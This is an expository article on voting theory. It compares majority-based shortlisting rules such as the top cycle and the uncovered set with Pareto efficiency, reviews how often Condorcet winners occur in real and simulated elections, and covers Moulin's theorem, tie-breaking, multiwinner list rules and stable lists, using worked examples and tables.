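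Brandt and Lederer also point out that the top cycle satisfies a weaker kind of efficiency, which compares whole lists before anyone makes the final choice. Suppose a chairperson will choose from the list, and the voters do not know the chairperson's ranking. A voter prefers one list to another if it gives a result at least as good whatever that ranking is, and a better one for some rankings. The voters never all prefer another list to the top cycle.

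In the original example, voter 1 would be happy to drop c from {a, b, c, d}, but voter 2 might not. If the chairperson likes c best and a second best, dropping c gives voter 2 their last choice, a. If a fair lottery decides, dropping c raises the chance of a from a quarter to a third. Any majority-based rule that meets the weaker condition must choose its list from within the top cycle, just as any that meets ordinary efficiency must choose from within the uncovered set.

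This defence is about lists, but the original complaint was about options. If the lottery picks c, all three voters will wish it had picked d. Even before the draw, every voter would prefer a lottery that gave c's one-quarter chance to d. The voters disagree about dropping c from the list only because that would also make a more likely.

The top cycle is also a poor filter for assignment problems, such as allocating offices to staff. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) shows that the top cycle contains every efficient assignment and some rather unattractive ones, while three versions of the uncovered set contain only efficient assignments.

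A small committee that already has everyone's rankings has little reason to use the plain top cycle. It can easily delete the dominated options first, and the only drawback is that the method no longer relies on majority comparisons alone. The choice is harder when the group knows only which option won each majority vote. It can then use the uncovered set, which is always efficient, or the top cycle, which is more robust. By the theorem, no majority-based list longer than the uncovered set is always efficient.

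## How long are the lists, and how often do the conflicts arise?

Long lists and dominated options are minor problems if they almost never occur. Researchers estimate how often they occur either by calculating from an assumption about how voters rank the options or by examining rankings from real votes. The usual starting assumption, called impartial culture, is that each voter independently submits a random strict ranking, with every ranking equally likely. Real voters don't behave this way, but the model is a useful benchmark for a group with no shared opinions.

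### How long is the Pareto list?

With two voters, the option that voter 1 ranks j-th is undominated exactly when voter 2 prefers it to all j − 1 options that voter 1 ranks higher. Each of these j options is equally likely to be the one voter 2 likes best, so the option is undominated with probability 1/j. Adding these probabilities for all m options gives an expected list length of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, which is about 2.9 for ten options and 5.2 for a hundred.

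The expected length for three voters follows from the two-voter result. Voter 3's third choice, for example, is on the list unless voters 1 and 2 both rank the same one of voter 3's top two choices above it. Two voters leave an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 of any three options undominated, so voter 3's third choice has a 1.83/3 ≈ 61% chance of being on the list. Adding up the chances for all ten of voter 3's choices gives an expected length of about 5.1. The same method gives the expected length for four voters, then five.

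| Voters | Expected length of the Pareto list, ten options |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 8.1 |
| 10 | more than 9.9 |
| 20 | more than 9.999 |

For larger groups, a simple bound is enough. The chance that all n voters prefer y to x is 1/2^n, and x has m − 1 possible dominators, so x is dominated with probability at most (m − 1)/2^n. With ten options and twenty voters, this is below 0.00001. O'Neill (1981), in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games*, studied the same model as a bargaining problem. According to *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*, O'Neill determined the whole distribution of the list's length, not just its average.

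Efficiency therefore excludes almost nothing in a large, divided group. It excludes more only when opinions are very widely shared. Suppose each voter independently has a 90% chance of preferring y to x. All the voters in a group of twenty then prefer y about 12% of the time. If the chance is 99%, all twenty prefer y about 82% of the time, but all the voters in a group of a hundred do so only about 37% of the time.

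### Majority-based lists with random majorities

Theorists have often assumed that a fair coin decides each majority comparison, without modelling voters' preferences. An option y covers x if y beats x and no other option loses to x while beating y. The probability that y beats x is 1/2, and each other option has a 3/4 chance of not both losing to x and beating y. With m options, y therefore covers x with probability 1/2 × (3/4)^(m−2). With ten options, there are on average 4.5 pairs in which one option covers the other. With fifty, the average is 0.0012, so the uncovered set almost always contains all fifty options.

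Moon and Moser showed in 1962 that the top cycle almost always contains every option in this model when there are many options. Mark Fey proved the same for the Banks set in 2008, and Alex Scott and Fey proved it for the minimal covering set in 2012. The bipartisan set is more selective, containing half of the options on average. Fisher and Reeves found in 1995 that it always has an odd number of members. When there are m options, the probability that it has k members, for odd k, is the number of ways of choosing k options from m, divided by 2^(m−1). With four options, it has one member half the time and three members half the time.

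These results extend to unequal odds. Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, let each pair of options have its own odds and required only that the weaker option have some minimum chance of winning. That minimum can shrink as the number of options, m, grows. The top cycle still almost always contains every option if the minimum shrinks more slowly than 1/m, and the uncovered set does if it shrinks more slowly than the square root of (log m)/m. For 1,000 options, these thresholds are 0.001 and 0.083, up to a constant factor. As the minimum falls, the uncovered set therefore starts to exclude weak options well before the top cycle does.

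All these theorems assume that the result of one comparison is independent of the others, which is false when voters have rankings. A voter who ranks x first supports x in every comparison, so an option that wins one comparison is more likely to win the next. Even so, Bell proved in 1981 that with many voters and random rankings, the top cycle almost always contains every option if there are enough options.

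### Majority-based lists with simulated voters

Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, point out that the theorems on random majorities contrast sharply with findings from real data. Seedig (2014), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, tried to address this contrast by simulating 51 voters and up to 30 options, running each setting 100 times. In six of his eight models, voters have proper rankings. One of these is impartial culture. In another, voters' rankings are noisy copies of a single shared ranking, and in a third, voters and options are points on a plane and voters prefer closer options.

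In all six models, every rule he tested except the top cycle removed at least 75% of the options on average when there were at least ten. So the uncovered set keeps at most 2.5 of ten options on average, even when rankings are completely random, while the Pareto list for 51 random rankings almost certainly has all ten. The top cycle was almost as long as the list from a very crude rule that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and all the options otherwise.

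Seedig notes that the lengths vary a lot because so many of the simulated groups have a Condorcet winner. A group typically gets a list with one option or, less often, a long one, and the average describes neither. Seedig also found little difference in length between the uncovered set and the finer sets inside it, such as the Banks set, so he concludes that a group should choose among them by their other properties.

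### How often is there a Condorcet winner?

When there is a Condorcet winner, all these majority-based rules list only that option. If a coin toss decides each comparison among ten options, a Condorcet winner exists about 2% of the time, but real elections almost always have one.

| Data | Number of votes | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked-choice elections in the United States | 538 | 99.63% |
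| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% |
| Australian mayoral and state elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% |

These figures come from *BallotRank* by Todd and Volić (2026), who collected the data to test a new voting method. The polls come from a free website where anyone can hold a ranked vote, and they are much smaller than public elections. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options.

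Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, examined 253 national elections in 59 countries, using rankings derived from surveys in which voters rated each party or candidate from 0 to 10. Only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential race, had a majority cycle instead of a Condorcet winner. To check whether the cycle could be due to chance in who took part in the survey, they drew 10,000 new samples from the respondents. Almost three quarters of the samples for Peru had no cycle. The cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups.

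Barbaro and Kurella think cycles are rare because most voters judge parties largely by ideology. Black's theorem rules out cycles only if every voter's ranking fits the same line, and in a large survey some rankings always fail to. But cycles will still be rare if voters seldom rank the party in the middle last. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD beat the Greens by only 8. A cycle could have arisen if the Greens had overtaken D66 and these two results had stayed the same, or if both results had flipped and D66 had stayed ahead of the Greens. The double flip was very unlikely, because only about 5% of respondents had the ranking that favours both flips (Greens, VVD, D66). Despite the narrow margins, hardly any of the new samples for this election contained a cycle.

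Shared opinions have a similar effect in generated elections. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) places 480 of them on a map that runs from complete agreement to every ranking being equally common. Only 55% have a Condorcet winner, but elections up to three quarters of the way from complete agreement to the other extreme are likely to have one.

Barbaro and Kurella cite a 2025 study by Desai and Kalandrakis that found Condorcet winners less often. In most of the 196 parliamentary elections it covered, no party beat every other. Every election did have a party that no other party beat, so the disagreement is about ties, not cycles. But ties can also put an inefficient alternative in the top cycle. In the earlier example, where two voters submit (x, y, z) and two submit (z, x, y), nothing beats x, and the top cycle still contains y, which everyone ranks below x.

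### How often does the top cycle contain a dominated option?

Brandt and Lederer give two reasons to expect inefficient top cycles to be rare. Dominance becomes unlikely as the number of voters grows, and most real elections have a Condorcet winner, in which case the top cycle contains only that option, which is undominated. An inefficient top cycle requires both a majority cycle and a pair of options that the voters rank unanimously. Dominance is common in groups that largely agree, but those groups usually have a Condorcet winner. Divided groups often have cycles but rarely agree unanimously about any pair.

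Without ties, the top cycle must also have at least four options for one of them to be Pareto-dominated. Suppose it had only three, x, y and z, and everyone preferred y to x. To be in the cycle, x must beat z. But everyone who prefers x to z also prefers y to z, so y would beat both of the others and there would be no cycle. The two American elections without a Condorcet winner in Todd and Volić's data both had cycles of three. In the 2021 race for a Minneapolis council seat, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Seedig reports that in real data the top cycle very rarely has more than three members.

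For three voters and four options, the inefficient cases can be counted exactly. Up to renaming the options, only one pattern of majorities puts all four in the top cycle, and it is the pattern in the three-voter example. In that pattern, a beats b, b beats d and d beats a. No voter can agree with all three of these majorities, so the three voters agree with them at most six times in total. Each majority needs at least two voters, so the total must be exactly six, and each voter must disagree with a different one of the three. The same holds for the cycle a, b, c. If everyone also prefers d to c, the only possible rankings are (a, b, d, c), (b, d, c, a) and (d, c, a, b), one for each voter.

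The example is thus unique up to renaming the options and voters. Renaming them in every possible way gives 144 of the 13,824 possible profiles, or one in 96. By comparison, one profile in nine has no Condorcet winner. Three voters with random rankings will therefore face a cycle fairly often, but a dominated option makes the shortlist in fewer than a tenth of those cases.

### What the frequencies mean for a small committee

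Cycles and ties are a bigger concern for a hiring panel of five than for a national electorate. The online polls resemble such a panel more closely than the other data sets do, and more than a quarter of the polls had no Condorcet winner. Ties probably explain some of these cases, since they are common in small groups. If each of four voters is equally likely to prefer either of two options, the group splits evenly 37.5% of the time.

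How likely a Condorcet winner is depends as much on the kind of decision as on the size of the group. Parties in an election are few and usually have a recognisable place on a political spectrum. Suppose instead that a committee of three departments votes on how to divide $100,000, and each department cares only about its own share. Any division would lose a majority vote to another that takes one department's money and splits it between the other two. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, even if past elections usually had one. Barbaro and Kurella themselves note that in theory a Condorcet winner is very unlikely when options differ in several respects.

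Frequencies are also poor evidence when someone chooses the options deliberately. If there is a cycle and no ties, anyone can make the top cycle inefficient by nominating a slightly worse copy of one of its members. Suppose a supplier whose bid is in the cycle submits the same bid again at a higher price, and everyone ranks it just below the original. The copy beats everything the original beats, including another member of the cycle, so it is in the top cycle too. In the three-voter example, c and d are related in this way. Someone who can nominate options can therefore deliberately create a profile that would turn up only once in 96 random draws.

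Frequencies are most useful to an organisation that must choose a rule before it knows the options. If its votes resemble public elections, it can expect the top cycle and the uncovered set to return the same single option nearly every time, so it can use the simpler rule. But if such an organisation wants several names for interviews, both rules will usually return too few, while the Pareto rule will return almost the whole field.

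## Can a fair and efficient list have a fixed length?

A panel with four interview slots wants four names every time, and a board with one vacancy wants one. The rules described so far cannot guarantee a list of the required length, because the length depends on the rankings.

Suppose three voters submit (a, b, c, d), (b, c, a, d) and (c, a, b, d). If we rename a to b, b to c and c to a, their rankings become (b, c, a, d), (c, a, b, d) and (a, b, c, d). These are the same three rankings from different voters, so anonymity requires the same list as before. Neutrality requires the old list with its candidates renamed in the same way. Both can hold only if the list contains all of a, b and c or none of them.

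That leaves three possible lists: {d}, {a, b, c} and all four options. An anonymous and neutral rule therefore can't select exactly two options at this profile. If it must select exactly one, it has to select d, which everyone ranks last.

### Moulin's theorem

In 1983 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which groups can avoid this problem when the list must have one name. An anonymous, neutral and efficient rule that always chooses exactly one option exists if and only if the number of voters has no prime factor less than or equal to the number of options. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) states this result and generalises it.

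| Options | Smallest groups that meet the condition | Share of all group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 50% |
| 3 or 4 | 5, 7, 11, 13 | 33% |
| 5 or 6 | 7, 11, 13, 17 | 27% |
| 10 | 11, 13, 17, 19 | 23% |
| 20 | 23, 29, 31, 37 | 17% |

A group that meets the condition has more voters than options, unless it has only one voter. A panel of five can meet it with four applicants, but not with five or more.

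The first half of the proof extends the three-voter example. Suppose a prime p divides the number of voters and is no larger than the number of options. Pick p options and divide the voters into p equal groups. The first group ranks the p options in some order, and each later group moves the previous group's first choice to the end of the p. All voters rank the remaining options below these, in the same order, so an efficient rule must choose one of the p options. Now rename each of the p options as the next one in the first group's order, and the last as the first. The groups only trade rankings, so an anonymous rule must choose the same option as before. A neutral rule must choose the next option instead, so an efficient rule cannot be both anonymous and neutral.

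The second half shows that when the condition holds, no renaming of the options can merely reshuffle the voters. Suppose one did. Repeating it a suitable number of times gives a renaming that also merely reshuffles the voters and moves options only in cycles of some prime length p. Each cycle contains p options, so p is no larger than the number of options. This new renaming changes every strict ranking, and applying it p times restores the original. The possible rankings therefore fall into sets of p, and the same number of voters must hold each ranking in a set. So p divides the number of voters, which contradicts the condition.

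We can now build a rule by grouping profiles into families, where two profiles belong to the same family if renaming options and swapping ballots between voters can turn one into the other. In each family, we choose any undominated option for one profile and carry this choice over to the other profiles by renaming. The choices never conflict, because two different renamings never produce the same set of ballots. The rule is efficient because renaming doesn't change which options dominate which.

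A rule built this way could be very arbitrary, but it doesn't have to be. Bubboloni and Gori prove that when the condition holds, a group can break the ties of any anonymous and neutral rule without losing either property. The Borda rule and Copeland's rule need such tie-breaking because both can select more than one option unless there are exactly two options and an odd number of voters.

### Fairness without efficiency

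Some groups that fail Moulin's condition can still have an anonymous and neutral rule that names one option if they give up efficiency. According to *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022), Moulin proved that such a rule exists if and only if the number of options cannot be written as a sum of divisors of the number of voters, where each divisor is greater than 1 and may be repeated. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) contains a proof.

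The only divisor of three, apart from 1, is three, so three voters can't have such a rule for three or six options, but they can for four. With four options, the rule must name d in the example at the start of this section. Four voters can have such a rule for three options, but it has to name c if two of them submit (a, b, c) and two submit (b, a, c).

Bubboloni and Gori cite Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly's result that, when there are more options than voters, anonymous and neutral rules for choosing one option behave even worse than this. A group that needs a single option is usually better off giving up a little fairness.

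### What tie-breaking costs

Groups that fail Moulin's condition routinely choose single winners by breaking ties. One method is to fix a ranking of the options in advance and choose the tied option ranked highest, which violates neutrality. Another is to let one voter's ranking decide, which violates anonymity. A lottery treats everyone equally before the draw, but the result no longer depends only on the rankings.

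Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves that this is unavoidable in a much more general setting, which includes sports and chess tournaments. If swapping the names of two tied players leaves all the available information unchanged, only something outside that information can separate them. Feys describes practical tie-breaking systems as "honest until forced to be arbitrary". At Wimbledon in 2010, the final set between John Isner and Nicolas Mahut went to 70–68, and the tournament later introduced a short playoff at 12–12. The playoff settles the match as a new contest, because the record up to that point can't separate the players.

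Many ties can be broken without an arbitrary choice. At the original three-voter profile, plurality rule ties a, b and d only because it counts nothing but first places, and d wins on Borda points. With the rankings (a, b, c, d), (b, c, a, d) and (c, a, b, d), however, a, b and c tie on Borda points too, and no other fair method can separate them.

Xia shows that any anonymous and neutral rule has a way of breaking ties that is fair at every profile where fairness is possible. A computer can break ties this way quickly when voters submit full rankings. With three voters and four options, using this method to break the Pareto rule's ties is unfair at only 48 of the 13,824 profiles, or one in 288. These are the profiles where all three voters rank the same option last and their rankings of the other three form a cycle. Breaking the Pareto rule's ties with a fixed ranking of the options instead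 violates neutrality whenever the voters don't all share a favourite, which happens at 15 profiles in 16.

Bubboloni and Gori consider another compromise, in which a group treats some of its members differently. A panel of six choosing among four applicants fails Moulin's condition because six is even. If the chair has a special role, the panel can treat the other five members equally and all applicants equally, and still always name one undominated applicant. One member with a special role is enough for a group of any size. Dividing the panel into two senior and four junior members doesn't help, because each part can still split evenly between two applicants.

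### Lists of several names

Strict efficiency rules out any fixed length greater than one. If all voters submit (a, b, c, d), a dominates every other option, so the only efficient list is {a}. For three voters and four options, a rule that is anonymous, neutral and efficient must return one option at this profile and three at the profile with the cycle.

Rules with a fixed length therefore need a weaker requirement. The usual one is pairwise Pareto optimality, under which no unlisted option may dominate a listed one. When all voters submit (a, b, c, d), the only list of two it allows is {a, b}. In the original three-voter example, where d dominates c, it excludes {a, c} and {b, c} but allows {c, d}.

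Whether {c, d} is a sensible list depends on its purpose. If the list fills two seats on a board, it may be a reasonable way to please voters who like both. If the group will pick one person from the list, including c wastes a place unless d might drop out.

A group can easily achieve pairwise Pareto optimality by listing the k options with the most Borda points, which works for the same reason that the Borda rule is efficient. Ties are again the difficulty. *Breaking ties in collective decision making* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2017) extends the earlier results to rules that return a list of k names, or several tied lists. If the number of voters has no prime factor less than or equal to the number of options, any anonymous and neutral rule of this kind has a fair way of settling on one list. Applying this to the rule that returns every pairwise Pareto optimal list of k names gives a fair rule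 that always returns one such list.

The condition is also necessary if the list must be pairwise Pareto optimal. Suppose two voters must name three of five options, and they submit (a, b, c, d, e) and (a, b, d, c, e). The list must contain a and b, because both voters rank them above the other three. It can't contain e without both c and d, which would make it too long. So the third name must be c or d, but a fair rule can't choose between them, because swapping c and d only swaps the voters. The same construction works for any prime that violates the condition and any list length short of the whole field. The voters agree on the top and bottom options, and the cycle goes between them, placed so that the list has room for some of its members but not all.

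A list of two is harder to make fair than a list of one. With three voters and four options, 192 profiles, or one in 72, have no fair list of two. These include profiles where everyone has the same favourite and the other three options form a cycle below it. Listing only the favourite would be fair, but there is no fair way to choose a second option.

Xia gives a general condition for lists of any length, which also covers ballots that rank only some of the options. It implies that no anonymous and neutral rule could always name one winner in New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, where voters could rank up to five candidates. With a large electorate, though, the kind of exact tie that would prevent a rule from naming one winner is extremely unlikely.

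Fairness is sometimes easier to achieve when the options are themselves voters. Suppose a committee of ten elects a subcommittee from three members who are standing. Bubboloni and Gori show that a rule can treat all the candidates alike and all the other members alike if the numbers of members and candidates have no common factor. Ten and three meet this condition but fail Moulin's, because ten is even.

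### Two acceptable options can make a bad pair

Pairwise Pareto optimality compares one option with another, so it can miss an improvement that requires replacing several options at once. In the four-voter example by Lainé and colleagues described earlier, no option dominates another, so even {x, y} is pairwise Pareto optimal. Yet {a, b} would give every voter their first and third choices, while {x, y} gives them their second and fourth. Aziz, Lang and Monnot use essentially the same example in *Computing Pareto Optimal Committees*.

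A better test compares whole lists. Asking voters to rank every possible list is impractical, so theorists infer some of the voters' preferences between lists from the rankings of single options.

The responsive extension assumes that replacing a listed option with one the voter ranks higher always improves the list. Equivalently, a voter compares the best options on the two lists, then the second best, and so on. One list is better if its option is never worse and is better at least once. For a voter with the ranking (a, b, c, d), this puts {a, b} first, {a, c} second, {b, d} fifth and {c, d} last. It doesn't rank {a, d} against {b, c}. If the voter's satisfaction with the four options is 10, 6, 5 and 0, then {b, c} has the higher total, but if it is 10, 4, 3 and 0, {a, d} does. The responsive extension ranks one list above another exactly when the first has the higher total for all numbers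 that fit the voter's ranking.

Under the lexicographic extension, which settles the remaining cases, the voter prefers the list with the better top option and compares the second-best options only if the top options are the same. The voter therefore ranks {a, d} above {b, c}. This extension suits voters who care mostly about having one good representative, and it agrees with the responsive extension wherever that gives an answer.

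Lainé and colleagues use these extensions to define three tests for a list, which they compare with all other lists of the same length:

- A list is possibly optimal if no other list is better for every voter under the responsive extension. There is then some way of filling in the missing comparisons that makes the list Pareto optimal.
- It is lexicographically optimal if no other list is better for every voter under the lexicographic extension.
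- It is necessarily optimal if, for each other list, some voter prefers the original under the responsive extension. The list is then Pareto optimal however the missing comparisons turn out.

Every necessarily optimal list is lexicographically optimal, and every lexicographically optimal list is possibly optimal. Every possibly optimal list is also pairwise Pareto optimal, because if an unlisted option dominated a listed one, swapping them would help everyone.

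Two voters with the rankings (a, x, y, b) and (b, x, y, a) are enough to tell the tests apart:

| List | Voter 1 gets | Voter 2 gets | Strongest test it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, x} | 1st and 2nd choices | 2nd and 4th | necessarily optimal |
| {b, x} | 2nd and 4th | 1st and 2nd | necessarily optimal |
| {a, b} | 1st and 4th | 1st and 4th | lexicographically optimal |
| {x, y} | 2nd and 3rd | 2nd and 3rd | possibly optimal |
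| {a, y} | 1st and 3rd | 3rd and 4th | none, since {a, x} is better for both |
| {b, y} | 3rd and 4th | 1st and 3rd | none, since {b, x} is better for both |

The strictest test favours the two most lopsided lists. Each is one voter's favourite pair, so no other list can be better for that voter. Passing the test is therefore little reason to choose a list. The same is true of efficiency for single options, since a dictator's favourite is always efficient. The choice between {a, b} and {x, y} depends on how much the voters value their favourites, which the rankings don't show.

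### Which rules pass

Lainé and colleagues apply the tests to the rules in the literature, many of which can return several tied lists. In the table, "one of the lists" means that at least one of the tied lists always passes, but others may fail.

| Rule | How it picks k names | Possibly optimal | Lexicographically optimal | Necessarily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectionist rule | The k names that make up the top k for the most voters | yes | yes | yes |
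| Single transferable vote | Elects options that reach a quota of first places, eliminates the weakest and transfers votes | yes | yes | no |
| Sequential plurality | Picks the option with the most first places, removes it and repeats | yes | yes | no |
| Borda | The k highest Borda scores | yes | no | no |
| Majoritarian compromise | Looks further down the ballots until k options have majority support | yes | no | no |
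| Single non-transferable vote | The k options with the most first places | one of the lists | one of the lists | no |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Maximises the total Borda points of each voter's best listed option | one of the lists | one of the lists | no |
| Bloc voting | The k options that appear most often in voters' top k | one of the lists | no | no |
| Greedy Chamberlin–Courant | Adds one name at a time to raise the Chamberlin–Courant score as much as possible | no | no | no |
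| Number of external defeats | Maximises majority wins of listed over unlisted options | no | no | no |

Some of the failures come from ties that a group could easily break well. If all voters have the same favourite, single non-transferable vote ties every list containing it, including lists whose other members everyone dislikes. Whenever at least k options are each some voter's favourite, every list this rule returns is lexicographically optimal. Chamberlin–Courant passes the lexicographic test if it breaks ties by voters' second-best listed options, then their third-best, and so on.

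Bloc voting can fail even pairwise Pareto optimality. Suppose four voters must choose two options. Two voters submit the ranking (z, y, x, u, v), one submits (x, u, z, y, v), and one submits (x, v, z, y, u). Options x, y and z each appear in two voters' top two, so {x, y} is one of the tied lists, even though it leaves out z and everyone ranks z above y. A group using bloc voting should at least check whether a tied list includes an option that everyone ranks below an omitted one.

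The Borda rule's failure on the lexicographic test is less worrying. With the rankings (a, x, y, z, w, b) and (b, x, y, z, w, a), it picks {x, y}, which gives both voters their second and third choices. Under the lexicographic extension, both would rather have {a, b}, their first and last choices, but many people would disagree. Lainé and colleagues say that failing this test is no reason to reject the Borda rule, and that passing it is a good argument for a rule only where voters care most about their favourite member.

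The perfectionist rule passes every test but has serious drawbacks. If 18 of 20 voters each have a different top four and the other two have the same top four, those two decide the whole list. Lainé and colleagues conclude that necessary optimality is too demanding. No rule that lists the k highest-scoring options can guarantee necessary optimality when k is at least two and there are more than 2k options.

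The number of external defeats rule fails more seriously, because it can fail even when there is no tie to break. Lainé and colleagues give an example with five voters and 14 options in which the rule's only list is {b, d}, but every voter prefers {a, c}. The voters disagree about which of a and c improves on b and which improves on d, so {b, d} still satisfies pairwise Pareto optimality. Majority support and optimality are still compatible, since a list whose members all beat every unlisted option is always possibly optimal.

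A group that already has a list may want to check whether another would be better for everyone. Aziz, Lang and Monnot prove that this check is computationally hard in general under the responsive extension, even though finding some optimal list from scratch is easy. The check is still practical for small committees, since a computer can quickly compare a list of five out of twenty candidates with every other possible list.

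### Almost everyone can prefer an unlisted option

All of these tests treat one dissenting voter as enough to defend a list. Single transferable vote passes the lexicographic test, so it never lists an option that an unlisted one dominates. But Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, show that it can come very close. Their example works as follows with nine voters, four options and one seat:

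| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | b, a, c, d |
| 2 | c, b, a, d |
| 4 | d, c, b, a |

A winner needs five votes. Option d starts with four, a and c have two each, and b has one. The rule eliminates b, whose vote goes to a. It then eliminates c. Both of c's voters rank b second, but b is already out, so their votes go to a. Option a wins by five votes to four, although seven of the nine voters prefer b to a.

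Each additional option roughly doubles the number of voters in the example, but the number who prefer a to b stays at two. With ten options there are 513 voters, and 511 of them prefer b to a. Option b loses because almost no voters rank it first, and single transferable vote eliminates it before counting its support lower down the ballots.

Aziz and colleagues also describe rules that avoid this. One of them repeatedly deletes the weakest option until k are left. In each round, every voter's support flows at the same steady rate to their favourite remaining option. An option is full once it has received one unit of support, and its supporters then move on to their next choice. The rule deletes the last option to fill up, then starts again without it. In the example with nine voters, d fills up first, then c, then b, so the rule deletes a in the first round.

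This rule guarantees that, for any listed option and any unlisted one, the share of voters who prefer the listed option is at least one divided by the number of options. With nine voters and four options, that is at least three voters. No rule can guarantee a larger share. If four voters submit the rankings (a, b, c, d), (b, c, d, a), (c, d, a, b) and (d, a, b, c), three of them prefer a to b, three prefer b to c, three prefer c to d, and three prefer d to a. Any list that leaves something out must therefore include an option that only one of the four voters prefers to some unlisted one.

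## Is there a list of k names that no majority would amend?

With nine voters and four options, the guarantee at the end of the last section still allows six voters to prefer an unlisted option to a listed one. A committee that decides by majority may therefore want a list that no majority would vote to change by replacing a listed name with an unlisted one.

William Gehrlein proposed this test in 1985. A list is called a weak Condorcet set, or stable for short, if no listed option loses to an unlisted one, though they may tie. A rule that must return k names is also called stable if it returns a stable list of k names whenever one exists.

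There may be no such list. In the original three-voter example, every list of one, two or three names fails. The list {a, b, d}, for instance, fails because c beats a. When there are no ties, every member of a stable list must beat every option outside it, so the list has to contain the whole top cycle, which here is all four options. When no stable list exists, a stable rule may return any list.

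### The methods that committees use

Under the rule of k names, a committee proposes a list and an outsider appoints someone from it. Barberà and Coelho collected six methods for choosing the list, used in selecting bishops, judges, prosecutors and university rectors. For rectors in Brazil, each elector voted for one person and the top three went on the list. When Chile's Supreme Court proposed three names for a court of appeal, each judge had two votes. Other committees give each member as many votes as there are places on the list, or hold a new vote for each place, sometimes requiring the winner to get more than half the votes.

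*How to choose a non-controversial list with k names* shows that, even when voters vote honestly, all six methods can fail to choose a stable list that exists. In its example, with 11 voters and nine candidates, each method returns either a list other than the stable one or no list, and several include a candidate who loses every comparison.

The 21-voter profile from the first section has the same problems. Its rankings are (w, x, y, z) for three voters, (w, y, x, z) for five, (x, z, y, w) for seven and (y, x, z, w) for six. A majority prefers y to each of the others, x to both z and w, and z to w. The only stable list of two is therefore {x, y}.

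| Method for two places | Result |
|---|---|
| One vote each, top two listed | {w, x} |
| Two votes each, top two listed | {x, y} |
| One vote each for the first place, then again for the second | {w, y} |
| The same, with a runoff between the top two each time | {x, z} |
| The same, but a winner needs more than half the votes | nobody wins the first place |

Two of the methods include w, whom most voters rank last. The runoff method leaves out y, the Condorcet winner, and includes z, whom every voter ranks below x.

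Giving each voter two votes works here, but it can fail badly even when the options lie on a line and voters prefer those closer to their favourite. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) has an example with six candidates in which every unlisted candidate beats both listed ones. This can happen with just nine voters. With the candidates numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, four voters could vote for 1 and 2, two for 3 and 4, one for 4 and 5, and two for 5 and 6. Candidates 1 and 2 would win with four votes each, because the other five voters split their votes. If those five all rank 1 and 2 last, they form a majority that prefers every unlisted candidate to both listed ones.

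Stable rules exist. A committee could check every list of k names and choose a stable one if there is any. Institutions nevertheless use unstable methods. One explanation, offered by Barberà and Coelho, is that stable rules can behave strangely when the length of the list changes.

### Adding a name can remove the others

Suppose a panel has chosen two people to interview and then finds time for a third. It would expect to keep the first two and add someone. Barberà and Coelho prove that no family of stable rules, with one rule for each length, always does this. Six voters and five options are enough to show why:

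| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Voter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | a | a | c | d | e |
| Second | b | b | b | d | e | c |
| Third | c | d | e | e | c | d |
| Fourth | d | e | c | a | a | a |
| Worst | e | c | d | b | b | b |

Everyone prefers a to b. Options c, d and e form a cycle in which c beats d, d beats e and e beats c, each by 4–2. Comparing a or b with c, d or e always gives a 3–3 tie.

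A stable list that contains c must also contain e, because e beats c. It must then contain d, which beats e. So a stable list contains all of c, d and e or none of them. Similarly, a stable list that contains b must contain a. This leaves exactly one stable list of each length:

| Length | Only stable list |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a} |
| 2 | {a, b} |
| 3 | {c, d, e} |
| 4 | {a, c, d, e} |
| 5 | {a, b, c, d, e} |

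When the list grows from two names to three, a stable rule has to drop both a and b. If the panel had already invited them to interview, it would have to withdraw both invitations because it had time for a third interview.

### Stability can require a dominated name

In the same profile, stability conflicts with efficiency. Option a dominates b, and nothing dominates a, c, d or e. These four undominated options form six pairs, each containing one or two of the cycle's three members. None of these pairs is stable, so a stable rule that must return two names has to list b.

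A stable list satisfies pairwise Pareto optimality, since an unlisted option that dominated a listed one would also beat it by majority. Here b's presence breaks only the stricter requirement, because a is also on the list.

If the official appoints b, all six voters will wish it had been a. But voters 1, 2 and 3 have a reason to want b as the second name on the list, because it stops the official from appointing c, d or e. The other three voters would rather have any of those in b's place. The group is evenly split, so no majority wants a change, which is all that stability requires.

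Majorities can also favour the dominated name. In the 21-voter example, the only stable list of three is {x, y, z}, although everyone prefers x to z. The only efficient list of three is {w, x, y}. A majority of 13 to 8 would rather have z on the list than w, so a committee that insists on three names must give up stability or efficiency.

### When stable lists grow without trouble

The problem with adding names arises only when there are ties. Without ties, one of any two stable lists contains the other, by the same argument as for the top cycle. So if a committee has an odd number of voters and no voter is indifferent between candidates, it can always lengthen a stable list without dropping any names.

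If preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged on a line as in Black's theorem, there is exactly one stable list of each length. Under this condition there is a Condorcet winner. Removing it leaves the other options on the same line, so they have a Condorcet winner too, and so on. This gives a majority ranking of all the options, and the stable list of k names consists of the first k. Each list therefore contains all the shorter ones.

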